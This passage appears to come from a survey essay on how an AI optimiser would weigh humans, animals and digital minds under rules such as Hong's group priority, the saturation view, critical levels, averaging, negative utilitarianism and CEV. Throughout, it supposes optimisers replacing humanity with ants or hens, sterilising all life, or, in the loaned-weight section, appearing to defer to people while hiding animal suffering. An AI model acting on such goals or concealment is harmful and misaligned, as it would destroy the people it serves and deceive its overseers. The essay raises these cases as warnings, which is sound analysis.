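The result also depends on how the designer divides beings into groups. Hong's view becomes ordinary priority for worse-off individuals if every individual is a separate group, and something close to total utilitarianism if all beings form one group. With the logarithm, humans get half of everything only when there are two groups. If a designer treated ten million animal species as separate groups, humans would get about a ten-millionth, which is again enough for about 1,000 people.

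Hong suggests that the groups that matter are usually those that help explain large differences in well-being. This test separates humans from super-beneficiaries and rules out grouping people by the first letter of their surname. But he says nobody can settle which groups matter without first judging which ways of dividing resources are better. This may be reasonable for a philosopher testing a theory against intuitions, but a designer who wants to use the theory to decide how to divide resources would already need to know which divisions are better.

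An optimiser might also create groups to raise its score. Hong imagines a society that begins to oppress its bald members slightly, splitting one group into two. Under the square-root rule, a single group with a welfare of 1,000 scores 31.6. Two groups with 500 and 499 score 44.7, although nobody is better off and some people are worse off. To block this, Hong holds that worlds containing different groups cannot be ranked against each other. He admits that dividing a society through oppression then no longer makes the world worse either.

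Because of this restriction, the theory also cannot rank a world with only humans against one with both humans and super-beneficiaries. It therefore gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries, and an optimising AI would need a further rule to decide whether to do so. Once they exist, though, under the theory it would be worse to let them replace humanity entirely.

Hong accepts another awkward result, which concerns a society with a few extremely happy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, but who have more welfare in total. If g is curved enough, adding one royal with a merely acceptable life is better than doubling the well-being of everyone in the masses. Hong accepts this partly because humans are the few compared with insects. Everything might go to insects under a rule that always favoured the masses, and would go to super-beneficiaries under one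 that always favoured the happiest.

### Similarity in place of groups

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, avoids sharp boundaries between groups. It places every possible kind of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each happy experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, but additional light makes less and less difference, and no spot can exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus that from bad ones. In a simplified version with nine kinds of experience, endless copies of one kind can bring the score close to 6 at most, while a world with every kind can approach 9.

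An optimiser following this rule would eventually stop copying its most efficient creature and try something else. How soon it stops depends on how quickly extra copies lose value. MacAskill, replying to comments on *The Saturation View*, says that you would start with whatever has the most well-being per unit of resources, and that an exact copy would add almost as much value as the original. Returns fall sharply only when there are vast numbers of near-duplicates. On a single planet, the optimiser might therefore act much like one that maximises total welfare, and fill the planet with ants before variety made any difference.

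At the largest scale, valuing variety would be a reason to keep some lives like ours, but perhaps only a few. MacAskill thinks even a future full of diverse and joyful human-inspired lives could miss most of the possible value if it had no alien or machine forms of life.

The map also leaves the designer with the same problem as Hong's groups. Forethought advises readers to treat the distances on it, for now, as mathematical structure chosen to give a plausible ranking of worlds. The essay identifies a more serious difficulty with suffering. If bad experiences saturate too, then in a world that already contains enough suffering of one kind, adding a huge amount more can be justified if it also creates one barely happy life. Letting suffering add up without limit avoids this, but then a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome can outweigh near-certain bliss.

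### Predators, parasites and surplus young

Even a perfect set of weights would not determine how an optimiser should run an ecosystem. Predators are usually within a few times the size of their prey, so their resource-based weights are roughly equal, but predators cannot eat without killing prey. Dearnaley sees two options. The AI could let predators die out, apart from a small breeding population, or it could feed them something that isn't sentient.

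The first option has wide effects. After people eliminated wolves from most of Europe and North America, deer multiplied and changed where they grazed, and many plants and insects declined or vanished. In the sea, almost every animal visible to the naked eye eats other animals, so removing the carnivores would leave few visible animals.

The second option means designing a diet for every carnivore, down to water fleas and millimetre-long crustaceans. Many snakes eat only food that wriggles. House cats hunt even when they are full, so Dearnaley imagines tiny robots following predators to stop them from catching anything. Genetically engineering the animals' instincts might be easier. But if civilisation collapsed, predators that could no longer hunt would starve, so he thinks any such change should wear off after a few days without food.

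Parasites are harder still, because many can live only inside another animal. To keep them alive without harming anyone, the AI would have to grow living host tissue with no working neurons. Dearnaley seems willing to lose some of them. He notes that nobody objects to the campaign to eradicate the guinea worm, which burrows through human flesh for months. An optimiser that gave the worms any positive weight would need a reason to accept their eradication.

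In many species, most of the young die almost immediately. Horta argues in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* that these early deaths, from starvation or being eaten alive, make suffering in the wild vastly outweigh happiness, and that we should therefore try to intervene. If he is right, an optimiser would either transform such species or let them die out.

Whether a species' average welfare is negative can depend on when a being starts to count. Suppose a pair of salmon have 5,000 young. Two survive to adulthood and have lives worth 10 each, and the rest have brief lives worth −0.01 each. Their total welfare is about −30 if every hatchling counts and 20 if only adults do.

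If the AI prevented all deaths of young salmon, a single pair could produce more adults than a river's whole spawning run. The AI could allow only one pair to breed, but then the entire next generation would be siblings. Dearnaley concludes that it would need a contraceptive that left every pair with just over two viable eggs. Every population on Earth would then depend on the AI's birth control, and therefore on whether its designers had set the weights correctly.

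### Thresholds

Kyllönen, in *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics*, handles these conflicts with a threshold instead of a weight. Each species has its own level of welfare that counts as flourishing. Lives below that level make the world worse, and lives above it add nothing. An insect's level is much lower than an elephant's, so an insect that dies young falls only a little short. This keeps the vast numbers of such deaths from dominating the total. A second threshold is the population a species needs for its members to flourish. When a healthy herd loses a gazelle to a predator, only that gazelle's shortfall counts. In a dwindling herd, the death also harms the others' prospects, for example by making mates harder to find.

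The approach would usually favour protecting viable populations of both predators and prey, which is close to what many conservationists want. It would be disastrous as an optimiser's only measure of value, because an empty world has no shortfalls and so gets the best possible score. Kyllönen acknowledges a milder form of the problem, in which two contented lizards rank above billions of blissful people if just one of those people falls slightly short. Kyllönen answers that we should help that person and that other values belong in the overall judgement, but an optimiser would need those values in its measure from the start.

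Dearnaley suggests giving no weight to any species whose average adult has fewer than about a billion synapses. All mammals and birds would qualify, along with most reptiles and many fish, but almost no insects would, so predators of tiny animals could go on hunting as they do now. Bees or ants might qualify if a hive or nest counted as one mind. A threshold of ten trillion synapses would make the AI's task far easier, since it would exclude most mammals other than primates, whales and elephants. Dogs would be borderline, and cat owners would object to the exclusion of cats. He also considers counting only vertebrates, or only vertebrates other than fish, and expects endless argument about any of these lines.

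A threshold doesn't replace the weights, because if every animal above it counted equally, an optimiser would still fill the world with whichever qualifying animal needed the fewest resources. Going by Dearnaley's figures for ants and humans, an animal with a billion synapses would need nearly 700,000 times fewer resources than a human. Dearnaley therefore keeps resource-based weights above the threshold. An optimiser could also breed ants with larger brains, since they would need only ten times as many synapses as they have now to qualify.

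He thinks a civilisation with superintelligent AI, very cheap microscopic robots and advanced genetic engineering might eventually manage the whole project, after many mistakes. But he considers it far too hard for a first superintelligence, especially one whose goals people could not easily correct afterwards, and he urges designers not to stake humanity's survival on it. If they try anyway, he wants a fallback that withdraws moral weight from animals when things start to go wrong. Until the task becomes practical, he would count animals' welfare only to the extent that humans care about it.

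## Replacing the total: averages, critical levels and priority to the worst off

A designer could replace the total instead of adjusting how much each being adds to it. The best-known alternatives rank worlds by average welfare, subtract a fixed amount for every life, give priority to the worse off, ignore beings who do not yet exist, or count only suffering. Philosophers developed most of them to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion or to take suffering more seriously, without an optimiser in mind. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below give every species the same moral status, so species differ only in each individual's welfare, u, and the resources each individual needs.

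### Average welfare

Average utilitarianism divides total welfare by the number of beings, n:

overall value = (sum of u) ÷ n

If outcomes are ranked by average welfare, a trillion lives at a welfare of 1 are worse than ten billion at 100. Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would want its average welfare to be as high as possible. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) lists him among the few defenders of the average rule.

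Average welfare doesn't depend on how many resources each animal uses, so averaging removes the advantage of small animals. In the first section's example, humans had a welfare of 100, pigs 40 and hens 10. A world of humans alone averages 100, and adding one hen per human lowers the average to 55. The optimiser would therefore let hens and pigs die out, however contented they were. Reducing a hen's moral weight would change little. If each hen counts as a hundredth of an individual in both the sum and the headcount, a world of hens still averages 10.

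Maximising average welfare also endangers humans. Ten people with a welfare of 101 have a higher average than ten thousand with a welfare of 100, and a single digital mind at 1,000 has a higher average than either group. An AI following this rule would therefore nearly empty the world to make room for the happiest being it could build, whereas one maximising total welfare would fill the world with whichever beings produce the most welfare per unit of resources.

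The standard version averages welfare over everyone who ever lives. Killing a hen does not remove her from the count, and it may lower her lifetime welfare, so the optimiser would prevent births instead. If a designer averaged only over the beings alive at a given moment, painlessly killing anyone below the average would raise the score.

The rule also has strange implications for adding people. Suppose a thousand people each have a welfare of 100. Adding another thousand at 90 lowers the average to 95, but adding ten people in misery at −100 lowers it only to about 98, so by this rule it is better to add the ten miserable people. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

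The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise that multiplies average welfare by 1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1), where n is the number of people and k is between 0 and 1. Each extra person raises this multiplier a lot in a small population and almost not at all in a large one. Arrhenius tests the rule with k at 0.9 and a population of one person with welfare of 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. The rule therefore favors adding the person with negative welfare, so it too implies the Sadistic Conclusion. At the scale of a planet, Ng's rule behaves almost exactly like the average.

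### Critical levels

Critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend, keeps the sum but subtracts a fixed amount c for every life:

overall value = sum of (u − c)

Under a critical-level rule, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a critical level, c. If c is positive, adding a vast population of barely good lives makes the world worse, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. Unlike averaging, the rule also lets the optimiser compare two options without knowing the welfare of those whom the choice doesn't affect.

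The optimiser now favours the species with the highest (u − c)/r, where r is the amount of resources one individual needs. The figures below come from the first section's example, in which a human needs 100 units of resources, a pig 25 and a hen 1.

| Critical level | Humans | Pigs | Hens | Whom the optimiser creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 10 | Hens |
| 9 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 1 | Pigs |
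| 30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −20 | Humans |
| 101 | −0.01 | −2.44 | −91 | Nobody |

The rule favors humans only if the critical level is between 20 and 100. Below 20 it favors pigs or hens, and above 100 it counts even a flourishing human life as a loss. A designer who wants a future with people in it would have to set the critical level within that range without knowing exactly where human and animal welfare lie. No critical level would make the rule favor humans over digital minds that are happier and need fewer resources.

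A critical level also penalises short lives. Eight animals that live one after another for ten years each might together have 80 units of welfare, the same as a human who lives for 80 years. With c at 5, the human contributes 75 and the animals together contribute 40, because the rule subtracts 5 for each life.

The drawback is a severe form of the Sadistic Conclusion. With c at 30, a million contented hens lower the score by 20 million, while 100,000 people in torment at −80 lower it by only 11 million. An optimiser forced to create one group or the other would create the tormented people. If it could create neither, it would, but it would still treat a meadow full of contented mice as worse than bare rock, and would stop the mice from breeding.

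### When the average becomes a critical level

Average welfare depends on everyone, including beings that no choice can affect. Tarsney and Thomas call these beings the background population. They prove that when this population is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks options the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

The proof is short. Let the background contain N beings with average welfare c, and suppose an option adds n beings with total welfare T. The overall average is then:

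average = (T + N·c) ÷ (n + N)

Subtracting c from every option's score leaves the ranking unchanged and gives:

average − c = (T − n·c) ÷ (n + N)

The numerator equals the option's critical-level score. If N is far larger than any population the optimiser might add, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the numerator determines how the options rank.

Suppose we can add either 1,000 humans with a welfare of 100 each or 100,000 hens with a welfare of 10 each, and the background animals have an average welfare of 0.

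| Background animals | Average with the humans | Average with the hens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.91 |

With no background animals, the humans win easily. With more than 10,000, the hens win, because a critical level of 0 is the same as total utilitarianism and the hens have ten times as much welfare in total. Tarsney and Thomas give a general formula for the switching point. Suppose one option adds a beings and has a critical-level score of A, while the other adds b beings and has a lower score of B. The two rules agree once the number of background animals, N, exceeds (a·B − b·A) ÷ (A − B), which is 10,000 in this case.

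A designer who chose the average to avoid a world full of hens would therefore get one anyway. Ng's compromise and similar rules converge on the same critical-level view, but the size of the background population they need depends on the details of each rule.

### A critical level below zero

Tarsney and Thomas think the background may consist mainly of small wild animals, many of which die soon after birth, so its average welfare is probably close to zero and plausibly slightly negative. If it is negative, so is the critical level, and adding bad lives counts as an improvement when they are less bad than the average. For example, if a million animals have an average welfare of −1, adding another million at −0.5 raises the average to −0.75. Parfit objected to averaging for this reason. He imagined a hell whose tyrants promise that any children born there will suffer slightly less than their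 parents. Under averaging, that promise is a reason to have children.

An optimiser would prefer to create happy beings, but happiness can take more resources. Suppose the background population has an average welfare of −1 and is far larger than anything the optimiser could add. A neglected ant has a welfare of −0.5 and needs 1 unit of resources, while a contented ant has a welfare of 1 but needs 100 units of food and care. Per unit of resources, the neglected ant's welfare exceeds the background average by 0.5 and the contented ant's by 0.02. The optimiser would therefore fill the world with neglected ants, which a total utilitarian would never create.

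This depends on the number of animals that have already lived. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals, compared with roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10^20.

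Someone might reply that a mouse should count as only a small fraction of an individual. In the first version of the paper, circulated under the same title, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) test this by weighting animals by their number of cortical neurons. The weight multiplies both an animal's welfare and its share of the headcount, so it works like moral status. Humans have about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice, so if mice stand in for all other mammals, each mammal counts as 0.000348 of a human. The 2020 version says this cuts the background from 6.6 × 10^18 to 2.3 × 10^15. The first figure seems to be the number of years that mammals have lived rather than the number of mammals, which the same paper puts at 6.6 × 10^17. If so, the weighted figure should be about 2.3 × 10^14. Either weighted figure is more than 10,000 times the present human population.

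The 2024 version includes other weights. Giving a mouse a weight of one fiftieth, as Kagan suggests, leaves a background population of about 10^16, and weighting by both neurons and lifespan leaves about 10^13. No weighting that Tarsney and Thomas consider plausible makes the background population smaller than humanity.

They also calculate how much welfare the present generation should give up to avert a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future people from existing. In their example, the 10 billion people alive now each have a welfare of 1, the future people would each have 2, and the background population averages 0. Under average utilitarianism with no background population, the present generation should give up about 0.0002 units per person to cut the risk by one in 10,000. With a background population of 10^13, it should give up 0.4 units per person.

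Even a background population larger than humanity might be too small to make an average-maximiser behave like a total-maximiser, because the optimiser could create far more minds than the background contains. Suppose 10^17 animals have lived with an average welfare of 0. Adding 10^15 minds at 100 raises the average to about 1, adding 10^17 raises it to 50 and adding 10^19 raises it to 99. Creating more minds therefore raises the average a great deal until they outnumber the dead animals, after which the optimiser gains more from making each mind happier. An average-maximiser limited to Earth might behave much like a total-maximiser, while one that could settle other stars would eventually go back to favouring the happiest minds. Tarsney and Thomas add that distant alien civilisations could make the background far larger, in which case nobody can tell whether its average welfare is high or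 low.

A designer might tell the system to ignore the past and average welfare only over the future. Tarsney and Thomas show that the system's later choices can then conflict with its earlier aims. Suppose it must first create either a short life at 0, which will be over before its next decision, or a later life at −1, which will still count at that decision. It must then create either three lives at 5 or one life at 6. If it starts with the life at 0, it will later ignore that life and choose the single life at 6, for an average of 3 from the starting point. If it starts with the life at −1, it will choose the three lives at 5, because they offset the negative life more, for an average of 3.5. So it chooses the life at −1, although the life at 0 followed by the three at 5 would have averaged 3.75.

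### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians apply to individuals the idea that Hong applied to groups. They replace each being's welfare with a function f that rises more and more slowly:

overall value = sum of f(u)

Most people would give a unit of pain relief to someone in agony rather than to someone already flourishing, and giving priority to the worst off supports that choice. Unlike a direct concern for equality, this view never implies that there is anything good in making the better-off worse off.

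If a small gain doubles in value for every 20 units by which its recipient is worse off, the same gain counts 32 times as much for a deer starving through the winter at −40 as for a human at 60. The optimiser would feed the deer unless the same resources would do the human at least 32 times as much good. Most humans would wait until every animal with a worse life had been helped, and each breeding season would bring more such animals. This demand led Kagan to give animals a lower status.

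Which animals come first depends on their capacity for welfare. A salmon hatchling that starves after a day may have a life only just below neutral. The worst off would then be the most miserable humans and the wild animals able to suffer intensely for a long time, such as large mammals with infected wounds. If the designer had instead given every species the same welfare range, starving hatchlings would also be among the worst off, and they would vastly outnumber the others.

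When the optimiser can create new beings, giving priority to the worst off puts humans at a greater disadvantage than total utilitarianism does. If f is the square root, each human life at welfare 100 is worth 10 and each hen's life at welfare 10 is worth about 3.2. The hens' lead over humans in value per unit of resources grows from 10 to 1 under total utilitarianism to about 32 to 1. The designer could subtract a critical level from f(u), but would then face the same problem of where to set it.

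Some economists give priority by welfare rank instead of welfare level. Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed a rule that orders beings from worst off to best off and multiplies the weight on their welfare by a fixed fraction at each step up. Even if that fraction is 0.999999, anyone with a billion beings below them has a weight of about 10^−434. With so many animals in the world, the rule would give almost no weight to nearly all humans. Tarsney and Thomas find that, when enough people already have a welfare of 100, the rule ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and another at 1,000.

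One egalitarian formula takes total welfare and subtracts a penalty for inequality, equal to a constant α times the population times the average welfare gap between any two beings. Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a large background population, this formula too behaves like a form of prioritarianism. If almost every background animal has a welfare of 0, a new life at u contributes u − 2α·|u|, where |u| is its distance from 0. With α at 0.25, a life at 100 adds 50 and a life at −100 subtracts 150. The formula penalises only inequality, but an optimiser using it would give bad lives three times as much weight as good ones, because so many small animals have lived and died with welfare close to 0.

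### Counting only those who already exist

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A simple version adds up welfare only for beings who exist now or will exist whatever the optimiser does:

overall value = sum of u over beings who exist in every available outcome

The best argument for it is that nobody misses out by never being born. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea in a slogan: we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

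This removes the incentive behind most of the takeovers described so far. An optimiser gains nothing by creating ants or digital minds, so it has no reason to remove humans to make room for them. On Dearnaley's figures, it could look after all the ants and all the people now alive.

The protection lasts for one lifetime. As Tarsney and Thomas note, following Parfit, almost any large choice changes which individuals are born later. The existence of future people and animals therefore depends on what the optimiser does, and the simple version gives their welfare no weight. The optimiser would have no reason to help humanity have children, and it could use up everything the next generation would need. Within a few years, it would no longer give any weight to ants or mice.

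Many people who hold such views make an exception for bad lives, and think that creating one makes things worse even though creating a good life doesn't make things better. An optimiser with this view would have a reason against every birth that might lead to a bad life and no reason in favour of any birth. It would care for everyone alive and prevent any more humans or animals from being born.

A designer might adopt a view like this by accident. Eckersley warns that training a system on the combined preferences of people who now exist may already commit it to a person-affecting view, and could let those people dictate to future generations.

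### Suffering alone

Negative utilitarianism, in its simplest form, ignores happiness:

overall value = −(sum of suffering)

The strongest reason to consider replacing the total may be that total utilitarianism implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which Arrhenius (2011) describes in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. It says that for any population with excellent lives, and any number of people in terrible suffering, a population made up of those suffering people and enough others whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius points out that someone could accept the original Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, on the grounds that suffering matters more.

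The usual objection to negative utilitarianism is that it makes an empty world the best possible one. Ingemar Hedenius made this argument in Swedish in 1955, against his own view that some evils are too great for any good to outweigh, and R. N. Smart made it in English in 1958. If someone could painlessly kill every sentient being, negative utilitarianism would make it right to do so, even in a paradise whose only flaw was an occasional mild pain. An optimiser could empty the world without violence by sterilising every human and animal, waiting for them to die, and preventing life from evolving again.

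The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) replies that total utilitarianism faces a similar objection. If someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings who had even slightly more total welfare, then under total utilitarianism it would be right to do so, even if Earth were a paradise. Dale Jamieson raised this point in 1984, but later philosophers rarely repeated it, though they kept citing the argument against negative utilitarianism.

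Knutsson thinks the total view may look worse than negative utilitarianism, because it would approve of a replacement that increased suffering as long as happiness increased by more, which negative utilitarianism would forbid. He also argues that killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, and that killing to create extra happiness is much harder to excuse. He would not regard the end of life on Earth as a great loss. He quotes two experts who rated the lives of caged hens at −8 and −7 on a scale from −10 to 10, and he believes that wild animals generally fare badly too. He also doubts that any experience is better than neutral, because what people call pleasure seems to him to be relief. His parallel does not depend on this last claim, which most readers will reject.

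Defenders of either theory can say that killing everyone would seldom be the best option in practice. If humans died out, there would be more room for suffering wild animals and nobody to help them, and sentient life could evolve again. Knutsson adds that an AI which killed humanity might spread through space and create many more sentient beings, which could greatly increase suffering. These are good reasons for a person not to try it, but they would not stop an optimiser able to sterilise a planet and keep it lifeless, although it might first travel widely to end suffering elsewhere. Similarly, an optimiser that could design new minds would nearly always have a better replacement for existing beings. The parallel between the theories is therefore closer for a powerful AI than for the human agents Knutsson considers, and it counts against giving such a system either goal.

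The debate has since moved to new cases. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections apply to both theories but offers others that he thinks apply only to the negative one. The reply argues that the other theory faces similar but worse objections. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead changes the theory by basing value on needs rather than on pleasure and pain, so that it does not create a duty to end all sentient life. If living beings need to go on living, this theory would give an optimiser a reason not to kill them, but it would give a reason to keep a species going only if it also counted preventing births as a harm.

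A milder view counts both happiness and suffering but gives suffering more weight. If a human life contains 120 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, it is worth 100 if the two count equally and −80 if suffering counts ten times as much. In the second case, the optimiser would stop creating humans and look for a design that could not suffer.

### What each rule gives up

Arrhenius's theorem from 2000 shows that nobody can fix all these problems at once. It concerns rules that rank every possible population by welfare alone, and proves that none of them can meet six conditions:

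1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. If adding some people who are worse off than everyone else makes things worse, adding a larger number who are worse off still is at least as bad.
3. For some number n, whoever else exists, adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives that are barely good.
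4. The rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.
5. The rule avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, so adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones.
6. An unequal population is never better than a perfectly equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Total | Condition 4 |
| Average, and Ng's compromise | Condition 5 |
| Critical level above zero | Condition 5 |
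| Critical level below zero | Conditions 4 and 5 |
| Prioritarian | Condition 4, or condition 5 with a positive critical level |
| Suffering only | Conditions 1 and 3 |
| Person-affecting | The assumption that only welfare matters, and not who has it |

The philosopher Theodore Sider found a rule that meets conditions 4 and 5 but not 3 and 6. It counts the happiest life in full, the next happiest at a fraction k, the next at k² and so on. With k at 0.9, two people at 50 score 95, while one at 60 and one at 39 score 95.1 despite their lower total. The rule ranks bad lives separately and counts the worst one in full, so in a world that already has many excellent lives, one slightly bad life can outweigh any number of further excellent ones. Sider rejected the rule because it favours inequality. An optimiser following it would concentrate resources on a few extremely happy beings.

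Arrhenius's 2011 theorem reaches a similar result from weaker conditions, and rules out theories that accept the Repugnant Conclusion but not a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas found a mistake in the proof, but showed that the same premises still imply a slightly weaker conclusion that he considers almost as repugnant.

The 2000 theorem also assumes that the rule can compare any two populations, so it would not apply to a system that left some pairs unranked, as Eckersley recommends. Arrhenius doubts that this is a satisfactory solution for anyone who thinks that only welfare matters. If the welfare of different beings can be compared, it is hard to see why a population with excellent lives could not be compared with one whose lives are barely good.

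## Extrapolating the wishes of humans only

The rules discussed so far all require a designer to choose a formula before the system starts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) instead bases the choice on what people would want on reflection. Because the standard version consults only living humans, animals get whatever protection those humans would want them to have.

### How CEV works

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A does what he said but doesn't help him. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

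A CEV system would model each person's mind and predict how that person's wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster and better, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up further in the company of others. Yudkowsky compares this to giving a mind new knowledge and a year to think, or seeing what it believes after another fifty years.

Someone can lose a desire by becoming more like the person they wish to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. By similar reasoning, someone who buys factory-farmed pork but thinks cruelty is wrong might have a volition against the farm.

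The system then looks for agreement. A wish counts for more if more people share it, if they feel strongly about it and if it doesn't contradict their other wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one among 60 per cent. A wish counts for less if the system can't predict it reliably, or if the person would need years of education to understand it.

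The system leaves people alone where their wishes disagree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and fuller account on a website about AI alignment, uses pizza toppings as an example. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, but people would still disagree about toppings. The AI should therefore stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings.

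Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the system to give civilisation emergency help, and to settle for good enough instead of maximising anything. CEV might therefore be much milder than the optimisers described so far. But it is only a starting point, because it would first work out what code humanity would want to run, and that could be a different system altogether. Yudkowsky would let the majority's volition decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

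### Why only living humans

Yudkowsky later defended extrapolating only humans' wishes on Arbital, starting from the possibility that we are wrong about animals. If animals ought to have a say, well-informed humans would want them to have one, and the AI would discover this. If well-informed humans wouldn't want that, giving animals a say from the start would make a mistake permanent. This argument depends on Yudkowsky's view that "right" means roughly what the speaker would want after full reflection, so it won't persuade someone who thinks a pig's pain matters whatever humans conclude.

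Animals' extrapolated wishes might also include things that nobody would welcome. Arbital describes a scenario in which animals outvote humans and choose a world where the animals now alive rule as god-emperors over other animals that suffer.

The same page acknowledges that these two arguments prove too much, because the AI's programmers could also use them to justify extrapolating only their own volitions. The programmers could argue that if including everyone else were right, their own extrapolated volitions would lead the AI to do so, and that other people's volitions might contain something horrible.

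The case for a human-only base therefore depends on a third argument, about who has to agree. People who might otherwise fight over a powerful AI need terms they can all accept, and giving every living person an equal say is simple enough for them to agree on. Animals don't fund the project, and they can't block it or feel cheated by it. If one group insisted on including hens, another could insist on including the dead. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them, which Arbital considers fair to everyone else.

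A reader's comment on the page questions whether an equal say for living humans is the obvious choice. Others might propose equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or weight in proportion to people's present power. The reader adds that equal votes are an odd way to prevent conflict, because they take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators best placed to cause trouble.

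The human-only base also includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who have no more power over an AI project than a dog does. Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, because they will live in the resulting future, and because their relatives might object. A dog will live in that future too, and its owner might object. So bargaining power alone doesn't explain where the line falls. The designers are also making a moral judgement about whom it is unkind to ignore. In *CEV*, Tomasik objects, much as Baum did, that any such line reflects the designers' own values. The same is true of a line around all sentient beings, since someone has to decide which beings are sentient.

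The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly thinks, in *Human Compatible* (2019), that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which already include concern for animals. Going further would mean building machines that give animals' interests more weight than people do, which Russell finds hard to defend. He expects animals to gain anyway, because much of the harm people do to them comes from short-sighted choices that a machine could help people avoid. Moret, by contrast, thinks that animals' own interests should count directly.

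### Loaned moral weight

Dearnaley's fallback puts the human-only position in utilitarian terms by counting animals' welfare only as far as humans care about it. In *Moral value for sentient animals alas not yet*, he calls this "second-hand moral worth" and expects large, cute and fluffy animals to benefit most. An animal's moral weight here multiplies its welfare, as moral status does, but humans can withdraw that weight.

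He also calls this "loaned" weight. If a child loves goldfish, the child's parents have a reason to treat goldfish well, but they lose that reason if the child comes to prefer cats.

Loans from billions of people can add up to a large weight. Suppose that each of 8 billion people values a unit of welfare in any hen a billionth as much as a unit of their own, and a unit in any other human a millionth as much. Adding up everyone's concern gives:

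weight of a hen = 8 billion × one billionth = 8

weight of a human = 1 + 8 billion × one millionth = 8,001

A hen then has about a thousandth of a human's weight. In the earlier comparison of energy use, chickens overtook humans at a weight of about 0.07, so an optimiser using these numbers would not replace people with hens. But if people cared a hundred times more about hens, a hen's weight would rise to a tenth of a human's. The optimiser would then replace people with hens if a hen had as much capacity for welfare as a human, even though each person would still value a hen's welfare at only a ten-millionth of their own.

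The calculation assumes that people care about every hen separately, including hens that don't exist yet. Most people probably want the hens that exist to live well, but don't care whether there are ten times as many. If so, loaned weight gives an optimiser little reason to create animals.

Loaned weight can also differ from CEV when people are mistaken. Dearnaley wants the AI's only ultimate goal to be human well-being. He says that if many people wanted everyone to obey a bearded old man in the sky, such an AI would not adopt this goal, but might try to appear to defer to him. An AI that treated people's concern for animals the same way could keep people happy by hiding the animals' suffering. CEV is based on what people would want if they knew the facts, so hiding the suffering wouldn't satisfy it.

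### An evolutionary alternative

Dearnaley has since proposed a replacement for CEV. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he argues that Yudkowsky's definition is too loose to show whether the extrapolation settles on any answer, or on only one. He proposes that an AI learn human values from evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour as a product of natural selection. Humans share a firm intuition against killing all humans, but their shared moral intuitions are vague or absent on many other questions, so they don't rank every possible outcome.

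In this account, giving others moral weight is a strategy that evolved because it helps social animals cooperate. It makes sense among humans, and perhaps between humans and dogs. An AI built to serve people is a tool, so Dearnaley gives it no moral weight. Hens and ants did evolve, but they can't join an alliance with humans, so they would still depend on humans loaning them moral weight.

Natural selection also encouraged loyalty to a small tribe. Dearnaley replies that in a world with nuclear weapons, people would be wise to count the whole species and its pets as their tribe. This is sensible, but it corrects our evolved intuitions instead of deriving values from them. He accepts that people need to reflect on their instincts and sometimes change them, so his alternative keeps part of CEV.

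An evolutionary explanation of a value can also be a reason to distrust it. If humans favour their own species because doing so helped their ancestors survive, that explains the preference without showing that animals matter less. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments mean for AI.

### What the system would do to animals

A human-only CEV would give an AI little reason to replace people with ants, because it doesn't maximise welfare and it takes into account people's wish to go on living. Dearnaley still sees a danger, because he thinks a superintelligence told to carry out CEV would find many arguments for equal weight in moral philosophers' work and extrapolate from them. This seems unlikely to doom humanity, since CEV extrapolates everyone's wishes and few people are moral philosophers. The danger would be real only if such arguments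 would persuade most people after enough thought.

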